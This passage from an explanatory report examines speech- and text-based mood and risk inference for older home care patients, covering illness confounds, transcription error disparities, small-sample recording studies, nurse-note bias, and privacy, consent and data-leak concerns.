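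| Dementia | Long searches for words, repetition, vague words such as "thing" | Anxiety, or low openness |
| Parkinson's disease | Quiet, hoarse, monotonous voice | Depression |
| Stroke | Slurred speech, missing or wrong words, sometimes flat intonation | Sadness, or low conscientiousness |
| Hearing loss | Loud or unclear speech, and answers that don't fit the question | Anger or disagreeableness |
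| Breathlessness | Short phrases with frequent pauses | Depression or anxiety |
| Medication | Slow or slurred speech from sedatives, hoarseness from steroid inhalers, a dry mouth from many drugs | Low mood or low energy |

Parkinson's disease is the clearest case. It can cause a quiet voice, a flat pitch and long pauses in people who aren't depressed, and these are among the signs that software uses to detect depression. If the disease raised every patient's depression score by half a standard deviation and scores were normally distributed, a tool with Kintsugi's published sensitivity and specificity would wrongly flag 45% of the patients who aren't depressed, up from 27%.

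Lowering the scores of everyone with Parkinson's disease would be risky, because the disease also makes depression more common. A vendor would first have to find out how much of the difference in scores comes from the disease's effect on the voice and how much from real depression. The PHQ-9 questionnaire may not separate the two, because it includes questions about tiredness, poor sleep and slow movement, which Parkinson's disease and heart failure can cause without depression.

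Comparing a patient's speech with her own earlier recordings would remove the effect of an old stroke, but not the effect of a condition that changes. The voice of someone with Parkinson's disease can weaken as a dose of medication wears off, so a patient may sound sadder at four o'clock than at two. If a patient's heart failure worsens, the software might label her longer pauses "low mood". It would have detected a real and urgent change, but the label would lead the nurse to ask about her mood instead of her breathing.

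A stroke can also make some people laugh or cry uncontrollably without feeling amused or sad. Software that correctly recognised the crying but took it as a sign of sadness would be wrong about their mood, as would a stranger on the phone.

The personality and mood studies described earlier are a poor guide to older patients, because many of the participants were young. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, which linked young adults' wording to depression, calls for tests on middle-aged and older people. Older people tend to report better emotional wellbeing, so the same gloomy phrase may mean something different at 82 than at 20.

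Even when a study includes ill people, software can sometimes predict their diagnosis without detecting signs of illness. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) reports that accuracy reached 73% on a standard benchmark when dementia was predicted from only the number of words and the age of the interviewer or patient. A mood tool could also rely on age, for example by giving higher depression scores to everyone who sounds old.

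### Transcription errors

The usual measure of an automatic transcript's quality is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic transcripts of home care patients' speech in New York with careful manual ones. Nurses recorded their visits with small microphones clipped to clothing, and the team chose ten long, clear recordings, five from Black patients and five from White patients. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings* (Yu, Vergez and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's general speech recognition system on a larger set of recordings, leaving out remarks of fewer than four words. The table adds results for older people's spontaneous speech from *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026).

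| Study | Speakers and setting | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolnoori and colleagues | White patients, nurse visits | Amazon, general | 33% (median) |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Black patients, nurse visits | Amazon, general | 50% (median) |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | White patients, nurse visits | Whisper | 72% (median) |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Black patients, nurse visits | Whisper | 75% (median) |
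| Yu and colleagues | Patients, clinician visits | Amazon, general | 26% |
| Yu and colleagues | Patients, phone calls with researchers | Amazon, general | 19% |
| *Can We Trust LLMs* | Older people, spontaneous speech | Whisper, three sizes | 8.6% to 10.1% |

The same version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, had both the highest error rate, a median of 73% in the nurse visits, and the lowest, 8.6% in the last study. The difference is probably due more to the recordings than to the speakers' age. In a conversation, the software must also work out who is talking, and it sometimes attributed a patient's words to the nurse. A vendor's error rate for one person speaking alone is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate on Friday's call.

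Error rates were highest for short remarks. In the New York recordings, Amazon's general system averaged 86% for remarks of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than 11. A short answer such as "I'm fine" gives the software very little speech to process, even before it tries to judge the patient's mood.

Transcription errors can also push scores in one direction. Zolnoori and colleagues ran LIWC on the transcripts and found that those from Amazon's general system contained too many emotion words, both positive and negative, and too few negations such as "not". The excess of emotion words was larger for Black patients, and the shortage of negations was mainly in their transcripts. A transcript could drop the "not" from "I am not scared", and the patient's emotion score would then be wrong even if the software scored every transcript the same way.

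Each group had only five patients, so one person with an unclear voice could account for much of the racial gap. But Zolnoori and colleagues cite an earlier study of commercial systems that found error rates nearly twice as high for African American speakers, so the direction of the gap is believable.

The New York patients were also easier to transcribe than many. Nurses had checked that they could hear, speak and understand well enough to take part without a caregiver's help. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) found that all three systems it tested on German speech had higher transcription error rates for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy speakers, and higher still for people with dementia.

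*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested speech recognition on English voice-assistant commands. Whisper's estimated error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for healthy adults, but no higher for people with mild impairment. The gap was smaller with the larger of the two Whisper versions, so better models may narrow it further. But commands are short and predictable, and long, rambling answers are harder to transcribe.

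Parkinson's disease and stroke can cause dysarthria, slurred or weak speech due to poor muscle control. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, concludes from earlier work that general-purpose systems need special adaptation to transcribe such speakers reliably. An agency could check a system by transcribing a few consenting patients' calls by hand and counting the system's errors.

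A transcript with few errors can still lack the words that matter. In the recordings of older people, Whisper tended to drop hesitations, which some tools use as a sign of depression or cognitive decline. A nurse checking the transcript would not notice the omissions, because it can read normally without "um".

Finding a bias in the scores themselves takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation, a study would need about 63 people with Parkinson's disease and 63 similar people without it. Detecting a drop in a tool's correlation with a questionnaire, from 0.4 in one group to 0.1 in another, would take about 150 people in each group. Many home care agencies don't have 150 patients with any one of these conditions, so vendors or groups of agencies would have to run such tests.

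## How are the tools used in home care?

Software that infers personality or mood has reached home care mainly through research projects and consumer products. Its scores are useful there only if they improve patients' care or health, which is a harder test to pass than matching a questionnaire.

### The Finnish proposals

Gain and Hotti, at the University of Eastern Finland, suggested in 2017 that professionals take inferred personality traits into account in preventive work and during interventions. Their paper does not discuss home care, and they did not profile any patients. They gave IBM's services the technical web page mentioned earlier, so the resulting profile arguably did not describe a person.

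They also used simple rules to turn IBM's definitions of 47 traits, needs and values into questions, as a starting point for discussion. For example, a definition containing "you are" became a question beginning "Am I". This may be the most useful part of the work, because a patient can answer a question or object to it.

Gain and Hotti also proposed that people answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and claimed that the answers would be directly comparable with IBM's scores. But IBM's scores were percentiles. If most people rate their own agreeableness at about 80, a patient who answers 70 is below average, while an IBM score of 70 would put her well above it.

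Their advice on whether the service was ready for use is hard to follow. They wrote that professionals in the field must help verify the algorithm before psychotherapists and others start using it, but two sentences later that the service can be used in interventions. They had found only one study that linked specific scores to behaviour, and the behaviour was reading articles about work or the environment.

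Talkspace, a platform where people exchange messages with licensed therapists, used IBM's Personality Insights to match users with therapists, according to Gain and Hotti. They also mention matching patients with doctors, saying that patients prefer doctors who resemble them. Even if that is true, patients may not get better faster with such a doctor. In tests outside Twitter, IBM's scores were almost unrelated to people's own answers, so many of the matches may have been little better than random.

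In 2018 the Finnish group extended the idea to 52 personality characteristics and 42 consumption preferences from the same IBM service. Its paper was again a discussion of possible interventions. IBM withdrew the service in 2021.

### Recorded visits in New York

Researchers at Columbia University work with VNS Health, a large non-profit home care provider in New York, to record nurses' visits to patients and look for signs that a patient will soon need emergency or hospital care. About one in three American home care patients needs such care.

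Nurses at first resisted having their conversations with patients recorded. Maryam Zolnoori, who led the research, said in *The Case For Recording Nurse-Patient Conversations In Home Health Care* (Famakinwa, 2023) that they worried about patients' privacy and saw no need for recordings because they already documented everything. But Zolnoori and colleagues cite research in which up to half of the risk factors discussed during visits never reached the patient's record, so recordings could contain useful information that the notes lack.

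The team's pilot study, *Utilizing patient-nurse verbal communication in building risk identification models* (2024), covered 126 conversations with 47 patients, eight of whom needed emergency or hospital care. The prediction model combined three sources:

- the Outcome and Assessment Information Set (OASIS), a standard assessment that US rules require for home care patients
- the clinicians' written notes
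- features of the recorded conversations

VNS Health's *Analyzing Speech Patterns as a Potential Screen for Health Risks* lists voice frequency and intensity, word choice and emotional expression among the speech features. In the pilot, high-risk patients' conversations contained more cues associated with risk, more "sadness" and "anxiety", and longer silences.

The best model had an F1 score of 94.12 out of 100, and adding the conversations had improved the score by 26%. F1, used earlier for depression detection, can be written as:

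F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + missed patients + false alarms)

The sample is small enough to infer the probable counts behind the F1 score. If the model flagged all eight high-risk patients and raised one false alarm, F1 would be 16/17, or 94.12%. The study also measured how often a high-risk patient scored higher than one of the others, and that result is consistent with these counts. Eight high-risk patients and 39 others make 312 pairs, and ranking 311 of them correctly gives the published 99.68%.

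The table shows how much a few patients can change the F1 score.

| High-risk patients flagged | High-risk patients missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 94.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 75.0 |

If the 26% is a relative gain, the score without the conversations was about 75, as in the last row. The whole improvement could then come from three patients, because the model would only need to flag two more correctly and one fewer by mistake.

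Even a model that identifies all eight patients could have a true sensitivity as low as 63% because of sampling error alone. The researchers also built the model from the most informative features, which can inflate a small study's results. Among 100 features unrelated to health, about five will differ "significantly" between eight patients and 39 others by chance. A model that uses those five will perform well on these patients but badly on new ones.

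Publicity for the study left out most of this uncertainty. Columbia Nursing's *Study Reveals the Role of Verbal Cues in Home Health Care* calls the 26% improvement "remarkable". VNS Health's article quotes Maxim Topaz, one of the lead investigators, as saying that speech recognition increases the models' accuracy by 26%. But the 26% is the improvement in F1. Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, rises from 91% in the last row of the table to 98% in the first.

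The pilot also doesn't show that the high-risk patients were sad. A "sadness" score can predict hospital care because it reflects talk of pain or breathlessness. The prediction would still be useful, but a nurse who saw only the word "sadness" would be misled. The software may also have relied on the questions worried nurses asked, much as models trained on the depression datasets relied on the interviewer's questions.

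### Larger studies of recorded conversations

VNS Health planned a database of 500 recordings to refine the method. *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) analysed 160 visits to 77 patients, recorded between June 2024 and May 2025. Twenty of the patients went to an emergency department or hospital within 60 days of starting home care.

Chen and colleagues used software to transcribe each visit and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn the transcript into a clinical note. The model then rated how ill the patient was from 1 (good health) to 5 (critical), using the note, the patient's vital signs (such as pulse, blood pressure and temperature) or both. The table shows the average ratings.

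| What GPT-4.1 used | Patients without emergency or hospital care | Patients with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs only | 1.60 | 1.73 |
| Note from the conversation | 2.38 | 3.18 |
| Both | 2.27 | 3.14 |

The conversations clearly contained information that the vital signs didn't. But the ratings are not forecasts, because the data includes visits made after patients came home from hospital. A patient who tells her nurse about last week's hospital stay will naturally get a high rating. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with clinicians' judgments, which they considered too costly to collect. The comparison matters because a nurse who has just spent half an hour with a patient could rate the patient from 1 to 5 in a few seconds.

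The study also tested whether the voice alone carries information about health. An audio version of GPT-4o described up to 30 seconds of each patient's speech, with instructions to ignore the words. As illness ratings rose, its descriptions of the voice shifted from smooth towards breathy and hoarse, and became less energetic. Its descriptions of emotion changed much less. "Neutral" and "calm" were the top two at every level of illness, and only the third varied, from "some mild concern" in the healthiest group to "resigned" in the sickest.

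This result is discouraging for mood detection. A nurse would learn very little from a tool that called nearly everyone calm, whether the patients were calm or just being polite to a visitor. The shifts in voice quality are more promising, but Chen and colleagues compared them with GPT-4.1's illness ratings, not with hospital visits. They acknowledge that the audio model may also have used what was said, despite its instructions.

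A newer VNS Health project is looking for cognitive decline. According to its protocol, *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia*, the researchers record three visits per patient, which should help to distinguish lasting features of a patient's speech from the effects of a bad day. A trained research assistant attends each visit to run the recorder. An agency recording visits routinely would have to do without the assistant, so its recordings would probably be worse.

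Researchers have also tried speech analysis on phone calls about palliative care, which aims to relieve pain and other symptoms of serious illness. Jiyoun Song's team at the University of Pennsylvania analysed group calls between clinicians, patients in long-term care at home and their family caregivers. The team used pitch, energy and pauses, along with transcripts and demographic and clinical data, to predict whether each patient would accept palliative care. The best model was right about two-thirds of the time, according to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. The researchers call the model a proof of concept that is not ready for clinical use.

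If two-thirds of the patients had made the same choice, one could do just as well by always predicting that choice. Song's team hopes signs of hesitation will help nurses explain things better, which seems reasonable. But an agency could also use a predicted refusal as a reason not to raise the subject, and many people who need palliative care already don't get it.

### Products for the home

Companies have been quicker than researchers to bring voice software into people's homes. JubileeTV claims to measure how an older person is doing emotionally by scoring family video calls, as described earlier, but everyday conversation has proved a poor source for such scores.

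ElliQ, a companion robot from Intuition Robotics, talks with users, suggests activities and reminds them about medication and appointments. Unlike most voice assistants, it can start a conversation. The company's main claims are about loneliness, not mood detection. Intuition Robotics reports that 95% of participants in its programmes felt less lonely and 75% more socially connected, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026).

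Those percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison group. People often accept a companion robot when they are unusually lonely, such as after a bereavement, and some would have felt better after a few months without it. People who dislike the robot may send it back before anyone surveys them, and those who keep it may give favorable answers to please whoever provided it.

In October 2026 the Sealy Center, at the University of Texas Medical Branch, was recruiting people aged 65 and over for an independent study in which they would live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The study will examine how people use the robot, what they find helpful and what doesn't fit into their day. Its director, Melissa Morrow, says that "If ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, that is a finding too." The study should give a more balanced picture than the company's percentages, but because it examines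 use, it can't establish whether the robot makes people healthier.

AI check-in calls are a simpler product. Black Enterprise's *'Checkwell Call' Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI To Address Challenges* (2026) describes a service that uses AI voice technology to check on older people and reassure their families. Such a service can be useful without inferring anyone's mood, for example by reporting that a patient didn't answer or said she had fallen.

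Audio monitors such as those from Sensi.AI listen in the home between calls and visits. In *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, Rowlands (2026) recommends an article by Steven Blum on AI monitoring of older people. Blum's article describes the devices as attractive to worried relatives and to home care agencies short of resources. These buyers may be satisfied even if the results are wrong. For example, a daughter may sleep better because an app reports that her mother is in a good mood, whether or not she is.

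Consumer advice now treats AI companions as ordinary purchases. Kiplinger's November 2026 guide, *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home*, covers them alongside wearable fall detectors. A fall alert is much easier to check than a mood score, because people can find out whether the patient fell but may never learn that a mood label was wrong.

### When the nurse is the author

Home care agencies already have a lot of text about their patients, but nurses and therapists write much of it. Software that analyses these notes may infer the personality and emotional state of the writer rather than the patient.

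The invented neuroticism formula from earlier shows one way this can happen. The words "I", "my" and "me" accounted for 0.6 of the patient's 3.4 points. A nurse who recorded the same complaints would write "pt" or "she", so the score would drop to 2.8 even if the note left nothing out.

The notes are also short. In Topaz, Song and colleagues' *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language for Black and Hispanic Patients* (2023), the average visit note had 298 characters, or roughly 50 words. Patients had about six notes each, or about 300 words in total, which is half of IBM's stated minimum for a personality profile.

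Topaz and colleagues studied 264,146 notes that clinicians at a large home care organisation wrote in 2019 about 45,384 patients. They searched for words that can cast doubt on what a patient says, such as "claims", "insists" and "admits". About 10% of the notes contained such a word, and 38% of patients had at least one of these notes. The figures in the last column of the table are adjusted for the patient's gender and for which clinician wrote the note.

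| Patients | Notes with judgement words | Odds compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 7.8% | 0.91 |
| Hispanic | 10.8% | 1.05 |
| Black | 10.7% | 1.09 |

The racial gap is small, at 12 or 13 extra notes per 1,000. The word list is also broad and includes "states", which nurses routinely use to report what a patient told them. Patients who refuse care more often would also have more of these words in their notes, whatever the nurse thought of them. But the gap remained after the adjustment, and a tool that treated such words as signs of a difficult personality would give Black and Hispanic patients slightly worse profiles on average.

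Differences between clinicians may matter more for personality scores. Topaz and colleagues' statistical model fitted the data much better when it included who had written each note, because some clinicians used judgement words more than others. One note in the study reads "patient refuses to wash legs and claims he is allergic to water". Another nurse might have written that water irritates the patient's skin. Software could easily rate the man as disagreeable from the first version but not the second.

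An agency could check for this problem with notes it already has, because many patients see more than one nurse. Suppose two nurses each write about the same two patients, and a tool scores agreeableness from 1 to 5. These scores are invented.

| | Notes by nurse A | Notes by nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| First patient | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Second patient | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The score changes by 1.1 points when the nurse changes but by only 0.1 when the patient changes, so a tool with results like these would mostly measure differences between nurses.

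Topaz and colleagues also found that each judgement word was associated with a visit about 21 minutes shorter. The average visit lasted 68 minutes. They suggest that clinicians may spend less time with patients they view negatively. A patient's refusal to have a dressing changed may also both shorten the visit and lead the clinician to write "refuses" or "insists" in the note. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

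A nurse's influence on the text can be useful. *Clinical Notes and Care Coordination Calls as Important Predictors of Emergency Care* (Evans, 2023), a VNS Health analysis, started with nearly 200 possible predictors of emergency or hospital care. The two strongest were the share of clinicians' notes that raised concerns (odds ratio 8.97) and frequent calls from clinicians to the patient's family (odds ratio 4.51). If some of those notes and calls came after the emergency, these figures overstate how well they predict it. Still, the analysis covered 86,866 periods of home care, compared with 47 patients in the recording pilot, and did not require anyone to wear a microphone.

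Notes that are good evidence of a nurse's concern can still be poor evidence of a patient's temperament. If an alert reads "several recent notes raise concerns", the next nurse can see where the information came from. A score for "neuroticism" based on the same notes hides the source and makes one colleague's opinion look like a measurement of the patient.

Recording patients directly only partly solves the problem. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote the notes that it then rated, so its choice of words replaced the nurse's. If a patient asked about pain says "no, not today" and a language model writes that the patient "denies" pain, software that scores the summary may rate the patient as defensive.

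### Has any patient benefited?

As with flags for depression, predicting an emergency helps only if a clinician acts on the prediction and the action works. The Columbia project has not reported reaching that stage. In its grant summary, the NIH, the US medical research agency that funds the project, describes alerts to clinicians as future work. The table shows what evidence each use would need.

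| Use | What the evidence covers so far | What would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits in interventions | A profile of a technical web page | Better results for patients whose clinicians see the profiles |
| Recorded nurse visits | Differences between patients with and without emergency care | Fewer emergencies when nurses receive alerts |
| Palliative care calls | Predictions of patients' decisions | More patients getting the care they want |
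| ElliQ | Loneliness figures from the company | Less loneliness than in a similar group without the robot |
| Mood scores after family calls | Scores offered to families | Earlier help for patients who are unwell, without more false alarms |

A proper trial of the tools on recorded visits looks feasible. If a third of patients normally need emergency or hospital care, and alerts reduced this to 28%, a trial would need about 1,330 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the researchers randomly assigned nurses instead of patients, which might be necessary because nurses who learn from the alerts could treat all their patients differently. The organisation in the study by Topaz and colleagues cared for more than 45,000 people in a year, so recording and transcribing thousands of visits reliably would be much harder than finding enough patients.

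The trial should also include a group whose nurses receive alerts based only on the notes and OASIS assessments. If those patients do just as well, there is no reason to record anyone. Similarly, a trial of a companion device could compare the device with and without its mood scores, because people may well feel less lonely when something talks to them every morning, whether or not the scores are accurate.

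Some possible benefits of recording require only the recording or an accurate transcript, not an inference such as a sadness score. Zolnoori and colleagues report that patients in the Columbia team's early studies thought recordings could help them review their nurse's instructions. Zolnoori also told Famakinwa that recordings can reduce the time nurses spend on paperwork.

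## What are the privacy and consent problems?

The label "sad" adds something to the recording of Friday's call that the hypothetical patient never told anyone. Such labels and scores are inferred data, meaning information about a person computed from other data. The patient may not know the label exists, and she would have trouble correcting it.

### What ordinary text gives away

People protect their privacy partly by choosing what to say, which works only if they can tell what their words reveal. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her email her manager for sick leave. A language model can make plausible guesses about her health, her job and how she gets on with her manager, even though she hasn't described any of them.

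By 2023, language models were already good at inferring simple facts about people from their writing. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested models on real Reddit profiles, asking for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of the first three was right up to 95% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human guessers. Anonymising the text did not prevent these inferences. A care agency that deletes names from messages before sending them to a vendor may therefore protect its patients less than it thinks.

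Personality and mood are much harder to infer than a home town. But *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that counting disclosures in such conversations misses part of the risk, because others can infer more than people disclose.

Nurses also draw conclusions all day from what patients say, without asking for a consent form, and most patients would want a nurse to notice a flat voice. But the patient knows that the nurse is listening, and can see her reaction and correct her. If the nurse writes down her impression, her name is on it. Software, by contrast, can score every call from every patient at almost no cost, without the patients seeing any of it.

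### Exposure and false labels

Inaccurate software can still harm patients. In the earlier example of depression screening, the software flagged 332 of 1,000 patients. It correctly identified 107 as depressed, some of whom may have wanted to keep that private, and wrongly labeled the other 225. More accurate software would mislabel fewer patients, but it would also reveal more patients' depression.

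Patients can have good reasons to hide their difficulties. *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* (Simon, Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes people who hide them from relatives and doctors because they are embarrassed or afraid of losing their independence. Simon and colleagues warn that a device's inferences about someone's mental abilities, right or wrong, could influence a decision to seek guardianship, which can take away that person's right to choose where to live.

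A false label is hard for a patient to dispute. She can correct a wrong date of birth by showing her birth certificate, but no document proves that she wasn't sad on a given day. Her own word may not help either, because older people tend to underreport symptoms of depression, and a nurse who knows this might take "I'm not depressed" as a sign that the software was right.

*Designing for dignity* describes two cases in which false alarms did harm. In a Californian pilot, a fall detector's repeated false alarms led social services to visit an older woman's home unannounced, and made her feel watched and powerless. At a dementia care facility, emotion-recognition software often wrongly flagged patients as agitated, yet the staff, who were best placed to notice its mistakes, came to rely more on its cues than on their own contact with patients.

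To study how people react to inferences about themselves, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of the inferences. The users considered 166 accurate. Fifteen were accurate but made the user uncomfortable, including one about a legal record and gender identity. Another 22 were inaccurate and also made the user uncomfortable. One user had pasted in a job advert, and the tool had treated a detail in it as a fact about the user. Similarly, if a home care patient read her sister's letter aloud on the phone, a tool analysing the call could treat details about the sister as facts about the patient.

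On average, the users were more curious than upset and rated their comfort 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The sample was small, nobody was over 54, and most used chatbots daily. The tool also selected half of the inferences because they were especially sensitive, so the figures don't show how often a typical inference would bother someone.

### Who holds Friday's call?

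The call can pass through six organisations before anyone acts on it. The table traces a plausible route for the hypothetical patient.

| Step | Who holds the data | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The care agency | The voices of the patient and the agency worker |
| Transcription | A speech recognition company | The audio, the words and a guess at who said them |
| Scoring | An analysis service | The audio or transcript, the scores and perhaps a log of the request |
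| Care record | The company that runs the agency's record system | The label "sad", next to her diagnoses and medication |
| Family | The company behind her daughter's app | The label, and perhaps a chart of past moods |
| Insurer | The company that pays for her care | Any part of the record that the agency sends to support a claim |

The early steps resemble what researchers in New York have done with nurse visits. For *Audio Recording Patient-Nurse Verbal Communications in Home Health Care Settings* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2022), nurses recorded visits with patients who had agreed to it, and the team uploaded the recordings to a secure server and transcribed a sample with Amazon's software. VNS Health's project on cognitive decline, *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia*, links each recording to the patient's medication list,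 clinical notes and messages between staff. This makes the recordings more useful to researchers, but a leak would also reveal more about the patient.

IBM's Watson services show how little control a patient has at the scoring step. According to IBM's 2018 code documentation, the services logged customers' requests and the results by default, and IBM used the logs to improve the services, though customers could opt out. By 2019, Premium customers were opted out by default, but Standard customers still had to tell IBM not to use their data (IBM, 2019).

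Personality Insights was an exception because IBM had disabled logging for it, so the service kept neither the text nor the profile, whatever the customer chose. The agency that requested a profile could still keep its own copy for years.

IBM's documentation says the company used log data from Watson Assistant, a product for building chatbots, to improve it unless a customer opted out or had an Enterprise plan. If a home care agency had used it to answer patients' messages, whoever set up the agency's software would have decided whether to opt out, and the patients would have had no setting to change.

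A patient may be happy for her nurse to know that she is feeling low but not want her daughter to know, because her daughter might start talking about a care home. Sharing with insurers is the most speculative step in the table, but *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* warns that data may reach insurers and commercial platforms without transparent oversight. This is a reason to ask an agency what data it sends with its claims.

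### What has already leaked

In December 2025 a hacker copied data on up to 3,651 patients from the cloud storage of Lena Health, a Houston company whose AI system coordinates patients' care, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack*. The data included names, dates of birth and recordings of phone calls, much like Friday's, in which patients discussed their health. The hacker exploited a weakness that the company hadn't yet fixed, although a fix was available.

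Other leaks involved therapy sessions and home care documents. The online health provider Confidant Health left 5.3 terabytes of data in an unsecured database, including audio and video of therapy sessions and notes on patients' moods, according to SC Magazine's *Misconfiguration exposes Confidant Health's mental health records*. FOX 4's *Sensitive patient health information leaked in Texas third-party software breach* reports a breach at Doctor Alliance, a company that many patients had probably never heard of, which home care companies use to get documents signed.

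A recording can also reach a company by accident. In Ontario, an AI transcription tool joined a virtual medical meeting without authorisation and exposed patients' information, according to *AI scribes and privacy risks* by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

Each extra holder adds to the risk. If n organisations hold some of a patient's data, and each has an independent chance p of a leak in any year, the chance of at least one leak in t years is:

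Chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If six organisations hold the data and each has a 2% chance of a breach per year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach over five years is about 45%, compared with about 10% for one organisation.

A leaked recording is also worse than a leaked password, since a patient can't change her voice. Anyone who has the Lena Health calls can analyse them again with future software, which may infer things about those patients that nobody could infer in 2025.

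### "Invisible to the patient"

In its slides for US regulators, Kintsugi described its depression software as "invisible to the patient". The company meant this as an advantage, since the patient talks normally and has nothing to fill in. A clinic could still have asked for permission first, so the phrase doesn't prove that anyone analysed calls in secret. But a patient who signed a form at registration may not realise months later that software is scoring her speech.

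Simon and colleagues describe consent as an informed choice, which requires a chance to weigh the options and their risks. For the hypothetical patient's mood scores, an honest request might read:

> We would like to use software to guess your mood from our Friday calls. It would be wrong about four times in ten. Your nurse would see the guess, and your daughter would see it only if you agree. If you say no, your care will stay the same.

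The error rate is roughly what would result from using the best correlation for sadness in the Texas recordings to classify patients as sadder or less sad than average. A vendor with better evidence could use a lower one. Some patients would consent despite the error rate, and others might reasonably ask what the guess is for.

Telling patients in advance may also make the software less upsetting. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, users' average comfort rating was 1.74 for inferences they found intrusive and surprising, but 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected. The groups contained only 23 and 12 inferences, and may also have differed in content.

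The last sentence of the request is the hardest to make true. A home care patient depends on the agency to wash her, dress her wounds or bring her medication, so she may worry that refusing will make her seem difficult, even if nobody threatens her. Agencies and device makers can add to the pressure by bundling, or offering several functions only as a package. Simon and colleagues describe a woman who wants a smart speaker for music and the weather but has to accept monitoring as well.

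### Who says yes to recording?

*Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* (Spens, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers phoned 246 patients aged 60 and over at a New York home care agency to ask them to join a study of speech and memory that would record them. The researchers reached 206, and 71 of these (34%) agreed on the phone.

Of the 135 who refused, 47 gave health reasons and 40 said they weren't interested. A caregiver refused in 12 cases. Only 10 objected to research, AI or audio recording, although some of the 40 may have had the same objection and preferred not to argue.

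Later, 54 of the 55 patients still eligible (98%) agreed to have a nurse's or therapist's visit recorded. Spens and colleagues present this as a sign that patients find recording acceptable. But these patients had already agreed to join the study and been through a recorded test, so the figure is weak evidence about the two-thirds who had turned the study down.

The patients who did not take part were more often in pain than those who did. About 35% of them needed help at least sometimes to read their medication labels, compared with 18% of those who took part. If an agency asks for consent to mood scoring on page nine of an admission pack, patients like these are the most likely to sign without reading it.

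Simple language helps, but it can also make a request sound milder than it is. The research assistant in the study called the cognitive tests "questionnaires", which sounds friendlier but is less accurate. The same problem would be much more serious if an agency described mood scoring as "making our calls better".

### Dementia and decisions by relatives

Simon and colleagues point out a paradox in software that detects dementia from speech. People should consent while they can still understand the software, but the decline it is meant to detect may have already begun. The same problem applies to mood scores, because a patient may develop dementia while the agency is still scoring her calls.

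A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself determine whether a patient can consent. According to *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, many people with dementia can make decisions with support, and assessors should see them when they are least confused. If a patient is least confused in the morning, a nurse might ask for consent then, explaining one thing at a time and asking her to say in her own words what the software does.

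One conversation about consent isn't enough for patients with dementia, because they may forget it. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a review of earlier studies, quotes researchers who found that people who forget why they agreed to monitoring can become anxious about being watched, and may switch off or destroy the equipment. This may be the only way they have left to withdraw, even if it also looks like a technical fault or a symptom.

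When a patient can't give consent, a relative often decides for her. The relative should consider what the patient would have wanted, but may also have her own interests. If the hypothetical patient's daughter approves the mood scores and also receives them on her phone, she is giving herself permission to see private information about her mother. The agency could reduce this conflict by letting her approve sharing the scores only with the nurse.

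The review also lists cases of open disagreement, in which a caregiver wanted a person with dementia to wear a device and the person did not. Overriding a mild objection might be justified for a fall alarm, because a missed fall can kill, but it is hard to justify for a mood label that is only slightly more accurate than a guess.

Withdrawing consent should be as simple as telling the nurse. Acting on the withdrawal takes considerable work, because different companies may hold the recording, transcript, score and app notification. If a vendor has used the recording to train a model, deleting the file won't undo the training. The agency should explain this before the first call, while the patient can still refuse.

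### Visitors and care workers

A recording in someone's home can also capture people who never agreed to be recorded. Simon and colleagues call this "bycatching", after the fish that nets catch by accident. They give the example of a device that detects cognitive decline in a roommate and wrongly attributes it to the device's owner. Mood scoring could make a similar error by adding a visiting daughter's anger to her mother's record.

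Care workers have less choice than visitors, because the home is their workplace. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), an interview study of domestic workers in the UK, participants mostly described themselves as bystanders with little control over their employers' cameras. One wanted a break area with no monitoring unless workers consented. But participants also saw advantages, since footage could settle disputes or show that they had done their work well.

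*Direct Support Professionals' Perspectives on Using Technology to Help Support Adults* reports similar doubts among American staff who support autistic adults. They made 21 comments about whether voice software would record information accurately, particularly from staff with different accents, and 11 about whether it would upset or interfere with clients. One worker objected, "you're listening to our conversations".

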